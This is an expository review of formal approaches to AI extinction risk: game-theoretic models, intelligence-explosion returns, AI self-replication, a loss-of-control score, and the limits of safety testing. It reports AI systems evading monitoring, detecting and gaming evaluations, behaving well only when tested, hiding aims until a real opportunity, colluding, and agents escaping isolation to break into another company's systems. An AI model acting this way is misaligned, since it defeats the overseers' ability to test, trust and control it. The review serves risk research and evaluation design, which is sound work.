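| An attempt at accuracy | Chess, as a picture of war between medieval kingdoms |

The adviser model fails the first requirement because it contains an action that is good by definition. It also has no outcome that represents extinction.

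A rigorous analysis also requires that outstanding experts be able to find near-optimal strategies for each goal and prove that they are near-optimal. They can do this for some versions of poker but not for the real world. Kovarik and colleagues think that each of the other requirements makes this harder, so a model that meets them all may be too complicated to solve. Experiments are the usual alternative to theory, but here they may require building the AI that people fear. If the danger is real, it might therefore be "invisible" to existing scientific methods.

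If so, the fact that no one has proved AI safe or dangerous is poor evidence about which it is, because researchers who work with simple models would have found no proof in either case.

In the comments on Kovarik's post, one reader called literal extinction an odd outcome to study, because whether an AI that had taken over would kill everyone might depend on hard-to-assess questions, such as whether aliens would pay it for copies of human minds. Kovarik replied that the choice of outcome hardly affects which properties a model needs. Another reader suggested a footnote redefining "extinction" as an outcome in which people are powerless and an AI that shares none of their concerns decides their fate, because a model of literal extinction would also have to cover the AI's strategic reasons for sparing people.

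### Can the problem be simplified?

Kovarik and colleagues make a good case that existing simple models are uninformative, but they offer the rest of their argument only as a possibility. A complicated system can still have a simple theory. A model of just 300 objects, each either intact or dismantled, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states. A running reactor contains vastly more than 300 neutrons, yet physicists can describe their growth with one number, because neutrons hardly affect one another and averages are enough. Averaging is less promising when an AI chooses its actions in response to everyone else's, though nobody has shown that it must fail.

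Their standard for a rigorous analysis is also stricter than necessary. A mathematician can show that a goal leads to extinction at the extreme by finding one strategy that causes extinction and proving that it achieves the goal better than any strategy that lets humanity survive. The best strategy must then also cause extinction, so the mathematician does not need to find it or anything close to it. The proof still has to cover every strategy that humanity would survive, but it needs only an upper limit on how well those strategies achieve the goal.

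As an alternative, Kovarik and colleagues suggest splitting the question into independent parts and studying each with a manageable model. This works to some extent. For example, one can model the effect of a flawed measure by assuming that the measure equals the true goal plus an independent error. If the goal and the error follow normal distributions with the same spread, each extra point on the measure brings half a point of the goal on average, even at the extreme. If instead the error has a heavy tail, like the death tolls of epidemics, and the goal does not, the highest scores come almost entirely from error, so choosing the option with the highest score is hardly better than choosing at random. Majka and El-Mhamdi, in *The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law*, formalize the law without assuming that the error is independent of the goal.

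Combining the parts is harder. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) observes that researchers discuss the parts of such arguments in separate literatures and rarely connect them. The parts also may not be independent. People have to specify an AI's restrictions as well as its goals, so whatever makes goals hard to specify probably also leaves gaps in the restrictions. Suppose the goal and the restriction each fail half the time. Both fail together 25% of the time if the failures are independent, but 50% of the time if they always have the same cause. A model of only one of them cannot show which figure is right.

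Splitting the argument for extinction into four steps is more useful for proving safety than for proving danger, because the argument needs all four, and reliably blocking any one of them blocks the argument. Whether a safety specification could block a step is a separate question. Even if it could, the argument covers only a single powerful AI with a goal its makers did not intend. Most of Critch and Tsimerman's stories do not require such an AI, and Kovarik and colleagues expect the risks from whole societies of people and machines to be just as hard to study formally.

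### Obedience and survival

Much research on AI safety has aimed at a simpler solution concept, in which one AI system does what one human stakeholder wants. Critch and Krueger call this single/single delegation. They think it would soon give way to many people delegating to many systems, because the makers could sell copies, rivals would build their own, outsiders would demand a share of control, and the makers might disagree about what to do with the system.

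In that case, obedience does not guarantee survival. Suppose 100 companies each own a perfectly obedient AI that can run an industrial process worth 10 units to its owner. Each process also does 0.2 units of damage to every company, including its owner's. Running the process nets its owner 9.8 units whatever the others do, so every owner orders it. With all 100 running, each owner gains 10 units but suffers 20 units of damage. If people can survive only 50 such processes, everyone dies, even though every AI has done exactly what its owner asked.

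Nor does survival require obedience. If 50 of the systems refused their orders, everyone would live.

The owners could negotiate a limit, perhaps with help from their AIs. Critch and Krueger set out this optimistic view and cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which countries agreed to stop producing chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. For the pessimistic view, they cite the stock market crash of May 6, 2010, which competing trading programs helped cause. If AI speeds up the economy, events may move much faster than diplomats can act. Critch and Krueger do not predict which view will prove right, but they recommend preparing technical solutions for many people and many systems before anyone needs them.

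Game theory's best-known solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. This is not enough for existential safety, because the outcome in which all 100 companies run their processes is a Nash equilibrium. A suitable solution concept would have to require both that the outcome is stable and that humanity survives it. It would also have to remain valid when new companies, people and systems join.

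Levine describes an attempt by Oesterheld and Conitzer to improve on ordinary equilibria. The owners of AI agents change the options and incentives their agents face so that no owner does worse than if the agents had played the original game. The owners don't need to predict how the agents will play. But if the original game would have killed everyone, the guarantee would still allow everyone to die. It also doesn't cover people who own no agent.

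### How far FairBot goes

The theorem that two FairBots cooperate is precise, unlike anything said so far about societies. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. The relevant solution concept is program equilibrium, which *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) explains as a Nash equilibrium in the choice of program. Each player submits a program that can read the other's code, and neither would gain by submitting a different one.

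A cruder program also achieves this by cooperating only with exact copies of itself. But if someone adds a comment to one copy, the two defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) shows that FairBot, by contrast, cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and can do so even if they use a different formal system for their proofs.

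*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the proof that two FairBots are in equilibrium. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a player who betrays a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. By Löb's theorem, two FairBots cooperate and get 2 each. Now suppose one player switches to another program. If the new program betrays FairBot, and the formal system proves only true statements, then FairBot cannot have proved that the new program would cooperate. FairBot therefore betrays it too, and the player who switched gets 1. If the new program cooperates, that player gets at most 2, so switching brings no gain in either case.

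This is a finished result, with the players, outcomes, solution concept and assumptions all stated. Levine reports that researchers have since checked this kind of cooperation by computer, using the proof language Lean. But two programs that always betray are also in equilibrium, since a player who switched would get at most 1. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation can be stable, but not that anyone will choose the programs that lead to it.

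By the standards of Kovarik and colleagues, the game is also far too simple to be informative about extinction. "Cooperate" is a basic action in it, no outcome stands for extinction, and the players can't take anything apart or even damage each other's code.

A society also has billions of members, and whether they survive can depend on the total of what they all do, as with the 100 companies, so a guarantee for each pair is not enough. People have no source code to read. AI systems do, but their behavior depends mostly on numbers learned in training, and nobody can routinely prove what a large neural network will do. Some researchers have therefore designed programs that run the opponent's code to see what it does, instead of searching for a proof. Each program occasionally acts without running the other's code, because otherwise the two would simulate each other forever. Another approach,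 called logical induction, assigns something like probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, which would let a program act on reasonable confidence.

These methods relax the demand for proof, but they don't settle whose cooperation is desirable. The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story in which police question two suspects separately, and the suspects cooperate with each other by keeping silent. If they are guilty, their cooperation is good for them and bad for everyone else. If AI systems colluded, as Levine fears, their cooperation would likewise be good for them and bad for humanity.

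## Does AI have a quantity like the multiplication factor or the reproduction number?

Physicists can tell from the multiplication factor, k, whether a chain reaction will grow, and epidemiologists can tell from the reproduction number, R, whether an outbreak will. Researchers have looked for similar numbers in AI that improves AI, in AI that copies itself, and in behavior that could lead to people losing control. To be as useful as k, a number needs an exact definition, a way to measure it before there is danger, and a reason to expect catastrophe once it crosses a threshold.

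### From Good to Yudkowsky

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". His argument leaves out how hard each improvement is to find. If the difficulty rises fast enough, even a much smarter designer will make slower progress.

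Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared AI self-improvement to the chain reaction in Chicago Pile-1. He treated k as a neutron's return on investment and asked what return an AI would get from using its intelligence to improve itself. With a return well below 1, the process dies out. Suppose, for example, that investing an amount of work w gains an AI only the logarithm of w. Investing 1,000 then gains 6.908, and reinvesting that gain raises the total gain only to 6.915. With a return just above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, until it doubles every year or every month. With a return far above 1, an AI rewrites its own software or acquires more computers, and becomes vastly more capable before anyone can build a new chip factory.

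Yudkowsky meant the comparison only as an illustration. Neutrons are interchangeable, so a physicist can count how many new neutrons each one produces, but nobody has a comparable unit of intelligence. He doubted that anyone could predict the critical point as exactly as Fermi had. He also noted that a uranium pile will not push a control rod back out, whereas an AI might work around the controls people put on it.

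### Returns to research

Later researchers replaced the metaphor with a measurable quantity. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the returns to research, r, from economics. Here r is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. For efficiency to double, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But after each doubling, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. The time for a doubling, compared with the time for the previous one, is therefore

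2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

This is below 1 when r is above 1, so each doubling is faster than the last. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Research for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times as much | 1.19 times as long | 6 doublings in the first year |
| 1 | 2 times as much | The same | 12 doublings in the first year |
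| 1.2 | 1.78 times as much | 0.89 times as long | 12 doublings in the first 7 months |

With r at 1.2, the doubling times never add up to more than 9.2 months, however many there are, so the equation predicts infinite efficiency by then. Since computers have physical limits, r must fall below 1 at some point, but nobody knows how soon. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that software could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times as efficient before that happens.

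AI keeps improving below the threshold of r = 1, though more and more slowly, whereas neutrons die out when k is below 1. Six doublings within a year would still make software 64 times as efficient.

Nor does r determine the pace. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the growth of software quality, A, by

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) E^λ

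where E is the amount of research labor, λ measures how much extra labor speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the labor, E is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). It rises over time if λ exceeds β, and r is λ/β. Using a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

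A λ of 1.40 is high. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually keep λ at or below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI put r at 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought also lists its estimates for less closely related software, from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical formulas.

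*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for Epoch AI, estimates r for image recognition, learning by trial and error, and language models. Its central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% range is entirely above 1 only for language models, where it runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The widest of the other ranges runs from 0.38 to 2.71. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 review, also found that the returns might be high enough for growth to accelerate, but that the evidence was inconclusive.

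Ho and Whitfill think their estimates have problems that even these wide ranges don't reflect. They measured research effort by counting published papers in each field, but language models depend on ideas from other fields, including one from image recognition. They also estimated r from OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power since late 2022. Those inputs grew slightly faster than software efficiency, which puts r at about 0.96. This method ignores what OpenAI learned from outsiders, so it probably underestimates r.

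Other errors could make estimates of r too high or too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that some inventions help much more when developers train larger models. Past gains may therefore owe more to growing computing power than to new ideas, in which case r would be lower once computing power stopped growing. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main phase of training. Most also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, while the number of AI researchers a computer can run depends on how efficiently it runs each one.

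### Experiments and computing power

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If the supply of computing power is fixed, a million AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the research input. In a standard economic model, this cuts the effective value of r to a third of its original value, so an estimate of 1.9 becomes 0.63 and all their estimates fall below 1.

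Whether an intelligence explosion can happen depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this as an elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of computing power limits research however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to build on one another so strongly that a constant number of human researchers could also cause one. If the elasticity is above 1, AI researchers can make up for a lack of experiments.

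Chan and colleagues conclude that the evidence is mixed. The evidence weighs against an explosion if useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, but researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this directly by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover.

Progress could be fast even with a bottleneck. In an example from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, with an elasticity a little below 1, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers makes software progress only about 30 times as fast, which is still a year of progress in about 12 days.

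### Two thresholds instead of one

Most of these models treat a better AI as equivalent to more AIs. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than an outstanding scientist. He therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do.

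An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit research output. With Tadepalli's preferred settings, even unlimited AI labor could raise output only about sixfold while people had to do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold while they had to do a tenth. If only capability improves, the fixed stock of computers is spread over more and more tasks, leaving less computing power for each.

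Each kind of improvement has its own returns, and both values must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates the returns at 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22). He estimated capability from the length of tasks that AI can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person takes. This length has doubled every four to seven months.

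When he drew values at random from the plausible ranges, an explosion followed in 49% of cases. The figure is close to half because the efficiency returns range from below 1 to above it, and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. The more useful finding is that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, but occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

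### The time each generation takes

Even an exact value of r would support weaker predictions than a value of k does. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that if the relation between capability and progress can take any form, no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out growth toward infinity in a finite time. Such growth depends on the returns at every later level of capability, and weak returns at one level can be followed by strong ones at the next. Fermi, by contrast, could extend his curve to layers he had not yet built because neutrons would behave the same way in them.

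Ord also objects that the usual equations treat improvement as continuous, whereas developers have to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. He calls the time this takes the generation time, as in epidemics and chain reactions. If a generation never takes less than a month, only twelve fit into a year, and twelve finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one. Growth can still accelerate, but it reaches infinity only if the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, which they can measure more easily than r.

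Another difficulty is that progress may accelerate on one reasonable measure of intelligence but not on another. For example, chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the standard rating scale, but that scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a given player have grown exponentially. A measure can even reach infinity harmlessly, as the average time between a system's mistakes does once the system stops making mistakes on a particular kind of task.

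### The evidence in 2026

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking this share, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. An AI leads work when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

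This is a rapid change, but the share of work that Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster research has become. Suppose the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of research time and now take none. If the other tasks take as long as before, research is only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people have to check its work.

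Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

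Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI's help, so AI could be contributing a lot even if the trend is steady. To estimate r from inside a company, researchers would need to know how it divides its spending among staff, experiments and AI that does research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures. They judge that AI does not yet contribute enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power, but that it is probably getting close.

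### AI that copies itself

The reproduction number used for epidemics applies almost unchanged to AI that spreads without permission. Let R be the average number of new working copies that each running copy starts before someone shuts it down. If a copy starts another every ten days and defenders shut it down after five, on average, R is 0.5 and the copies die out. If defenders take 20 days, R is 2 and the number of copies grows.

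Chance matters when there are few copies, as in a small outbreak. With constant rates of copying and shutdown, the descendants of a single copy die out with probability 1/R, so half of all escapes would fail when R is 2. This assumes, perhaps wrongly, that copies do not affect one another. In an incident that Chan and colleagues describe, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Copies that coordinated could protect one another, but a single security update might stop them all.

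Nobody has measured R for AI, but evaluators test some of the abilities an AI would need to spread by itself. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which covers obtaining resources, getting a model's files out of a developer's systems, starting a copy elsewhere and keeping it running. Given ten attempts, the best of five models had a better than even chance of succeeding in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but in only nine groups when given the hardest versions. The testers concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of spreading by itself. Later that year, the institute reported that success rates in its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, though it thought real attempts would probably fail.

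These results cannot be converted into R. If an AI has an even chance at each of four necessary steps, and success at one step does not affect the others, it completes all four about 6% of the time. The tests also do not measure whether an AI would try to spread, or how quickly defenders would find it. Evaluators could measure the rate of copying inside a sealed network, much as Fermi used small piles, but the rate of shutdown depends on the security of the whole internet and on what people do once they notice the copies.

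An R above 1 would not imply catastrophe either. Ordinary computer worms have spread with an R above 1 without threatening humanity, and most of their harm depended on what they did to the machines they reached. Copies of a capable AI could do much more harm, but how much depends on their abilities and goals, which R does not measure.

### A score for losing control

In November 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues in China and Britain proposed a score that does include abilities and goals. Their paper, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, borrows the idea from criminology, where some theories explain crime by a combination of motive, ability and weak control. The researchers test an AI for three factors: misaligned motive, such as seeking power or trying to preserve itself; harm-enabling capability, such as skill at hacking; and monitoring evasion, such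 as deceiving people or deliberately doing badly on tests. They divide these factors into 13 aspects, which they measure with 29 tasks.

The overall score is the product of the three factor scores. An AI with scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 gets 0.064, while one with 0.5 for each gets 0.125. Multiplying makes sense if losing control requires all three factors, since a score of zero on any of them makes the product zero. But people could also lose control to an AI that doesn't need to evade monitoring because nobody is monitoring it.

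Huang and colleagues tested the score by running 13 models through 20 simulated scenarios, each with 20 versions. They counted a failure when a model achieved the harmful goal and another AI, reading the record afterward, did not detect it. Across all model-scenario pairs, the correlation between score and failure rate was 0.57, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation. When they averaged each model's results over the scenarios, the correlation across models was 0.84. The score measured more than capability. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but GPT-5.2 failed less often.

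The failures all occurred in simulations, so the correlation does not show that the score predicts failures in real use. The simulations were also closely related to the score, because Huang and colleagues built each scenario around one aspect of each factor and then compared the failures with the models' scores on those same aspects. In one published example, the instructions told the model to hide a forbidden copy of malicious software, so a failure there is partly a failure to refuse, which is different from developing a harmful goal unprompted.

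The score also has no threshold. Even if it correlated perfectly with failure rates, it would only rank the models, because doubling every failure rate would leave the correlation unchanged. The threshold of 1 for k follows from counting neutrons, but no equation connects a score of 0.3 or 0.6 with what happens next. At best, developers can use the score to decide which systems to examine more closely and which factor to work on.

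### Fast growth and survival

The quantity that grows in a reactor is itself dangerous, but more capable AI is not harmful in itself. Yudkowsky, who thought an intelligence explosion would probably be very fast, wrote that whether it would be good or bad depended strictly on the AI's goals. Two explosions with the same r could therefore have opposite outcomes.

Speed matters because faster progress leaves people less time to adapt. Suppose they need six months to understand and adapt to each doubling of AI's capability. They can keep up if capability doubles every six months, but if it doubles every month, they will have adapted to only two of the 12 doublings after a year. This is true whether r is 1.2 or 0.8. Ord makes the same point about a constant tenfold speed-up, which would bring a decade of progress every year without any explosion. Slow progress does not guarantee survival either,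 since people could gradually hand over power to AI that improves at a steady pace.

AI could also speed up the work of making AI safe, so the outcome depends partly on which kind of work gains more. Chan and colleagues expect defenses to keep up best where they are mostly digital, as in computer security. AI could design a virus and a vaccine equally fast, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to make the vaccine and give it to each person. The outcome also depends on how developers divide their resources. According to Mint, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research and development computing power for safety work in one week of July 2026.

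A number more relevant to survival might count flaws instead of improvements. Nobody knows how to count the flaws in an AI's goals, but suppose each one leads, on average, to m flaws in the successor that AI helps build. After ten generations, 100 flaws would become about 35 if m were 0.9 and about 260 if m were 1.1. With m above 1, shorter generations would only bring the danger sooner. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic has described a similar worry that when AI builds its own successors, rare cases of misalignment could become more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

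## What can tests and learning theory say about failures never observed?

Testers can count an AI system's failures but not its flaws. Even if a system has never failed, they can calculate how often it might fail, provided the tests meet certain conditions. AI systems often violate those conditions, and researchers are looking for methods that apply more widely.

### What a clean record rules out

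The Sun's survival puts an upper bound on the risk from colliders, and the same reasoning applies to any record without failures. After n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a system's failure rate is about 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

After 3,000 clean tests the bound is 1 in 1,000, so the tests do not exclude a failure rate that would mean about 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to 1 in a million takes three million clean tests. If even one failure would be a disaster, the bound must be lower still. A million uses have a 95% chance of passing without a failure only if the rate is below about 1 in 20 million, and it takes about 58 million clean tests to establish that.

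Laplace's rule gives a best guess rather than a bound, assuming that every failure rate was equally likely before testing. Under this rule, after n clean tests, the chance that the next m uses are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). When m equals n, this is about one half. After 3,000 clean tests, the chance of a million clean uses is only 0.3%. The assumption may be too pessimistic for a carefully designed system, but anyone who starts out more confident needs a reason that does not come from the tests.

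Engineers ran into this limit decades ago with aircraft software. A common target was one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the 3/n rule, showing that software meets this target takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once. Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods could not establish such reliability. Extrapolating from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs still required enormous amounts of testing. Having several teams write separate programs that vote on each decision did not solve the problem either, because the calculation assumes that the programs fail independently, and confirming that at such low rates would also take far too much testing.

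Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They pointed out that a system that has run for a long time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without a failure. They thought other evidence, such as good design practice, added only modestly to what tests could establish.

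The objection to voting programs also applies to AI systems that monitor other AI systems. If one harmful action in 10,000 is of a kind that any monitor would miss, adding monitors cannot bring the undetected share below one in 10,000, and a thousand tests would probably not reveal the problem.

### Tests that differ from use

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble later use, and both conditions are hard to meet. A hundred rewordings of one question are closer to one test than to a hundred. If 3,000 tests consist of 30 situations with 100 near-copies each, the bound is about 10% rather than 0.1%.

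Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of testing and those of use. If the shift is limited, so that no kind of situation is more than c times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in the tests. If c is 100, the bound from 3,000 independent tests without a failure rises from 0.1% to 10%. If people use the system in a kind of situation that the tests never included, c is infinite and there is no bound.

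In a standard example that Levine gives, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right rather than to reach the coin. It could have passed a million more tests with the coin in its usual place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still played skillfully but headed for the wrong place.

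Some distribution shift is unavoidable when testing for extinction risk. No responsible tester would give an AI system a real opportunity to take control, so its first one would come in deployment. A tester can simulate the opportunity, but the result then depends on whether the system can tell it is simulated.

### Systems that recognize tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before companies release them. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI are weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) also gives this figure.

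A model that considers this possibility may not act on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic's own audit came closer to measuring the effect. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how strongly awareness of a test had affected the model. In 43% of transcripts, the awareness was connected to a concrete choice or action, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic said almost nothing about how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

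Models may behave worse in tests than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. The models wrote in their reasoning that someone was evaluating them in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 24% in real use.

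Models that correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 23% for those that interpreted it as being about resisting malicious instructions and the warning as a possible trick. The study had few models, and its test cases only approximately matched real ones. Still, a clean test record can evidently overstate or understate how safe a model is, and we can't correct for the error without knowing which.

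OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also reports that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use. Developers can still use the test to compare models, but a ranking does not give an upper bound on how often the best model fails.

Suppose a system behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and it suspects 96% of them. Then only 120 of 3,000 clean tests are informative, and the 3/n rule's upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 2.5%. A system that was deliberately hiding its aims could go further and wait for an opportunity that no tester could fake, in which case no number of clean tests would be evidence that it wasn't hiding them.

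For tests to be evidence about extinction risk, developers would have to show that a system behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Making the tests more realistic is only a temporary substitute. OpenAI expects that environments which seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that even replaying a real task can reveal the test if the simulated responses are inconsistent.

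Developers also search for failures deliberately. OpenAI gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to vary tasks and provoke bad behavior, and these auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. Such a search can uncover failures that random tests would miss. But if it finds none, the 3/n rule doesn't apply, because the auditors' cases are not a random sample of those the model will meet in later use.

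### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A test can measure how likely a model is to give a harmful answer, as well as whether it gives one. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query may get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a given behavior its elicitation probability. They measure it for a few hundred queries and use the highest values to forecast the highest elicitation probability among many thousands.

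The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape and convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. The score of the riskiest of n queries should then rise linearly with ln n. Equivalently, −ln p for that query should shrink by the same factor every time n grows tenfold.

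For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has moved a third closer to zero. If it moves by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in queries, the forecasts are as follows.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | Source |
|---|---|---|
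| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

A developer who saw only the first two rows might think the model was safe.

To test the Gumbel method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries designed to get instructions for making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores among 100 to 1,000 queries and used it to forecast the risk from the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some misses were so large that the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, against 34% for the Gumbel method.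 Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make developers overconfident.

They also forecast the chance that at least one of many queries would produce a particular harmful answer. This chance can be high even when each query carries little risk, because the risks accumulate. Forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

A third set of experiments concerned behavior closer to a loss of control. The models answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying themselves elsewhere, with up to 100,000 different background instructions. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. Developers most need a forecast when no instruction in the sample has pushed that probability above one half, but in those cases the error was 14 points, only a little better than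 the log-normal method's 18.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated to at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had measured, and they did not study distribution shift. They note that companies' models handle billions of queries a day. Forecasting the worst of a billion queries from a sample of 1,000 would mean extrapolating a million-fold.

The line would have to continue that far to be useful for extinction, and there is reason to doubt that it would. It describes queries that differ in how strongly they push a model toward a harmful answer. An AI with its own aims might behave well in every ordinary situation and badly as soon as it had a real chance of success. Its elicitation probability would then jump from near zero to near one, and the ten riskiest queries in a test might give no hint of the jump. The heavy-tailed record of pandemics has the same problem, because no curve fitted to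 natural diseases can account for an engineered one. The method also requires harm that someone can recognize in a single answer, whereas a takeover would involve a long series of actions.

### Estimates from inside the network

Researchers can also study the network itself. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) sets out the problem of low probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a given network's output has a specified property, such as being a particular word, when the inputs come from an exactly specified distribution and the property is too rare to turn up in random samples.

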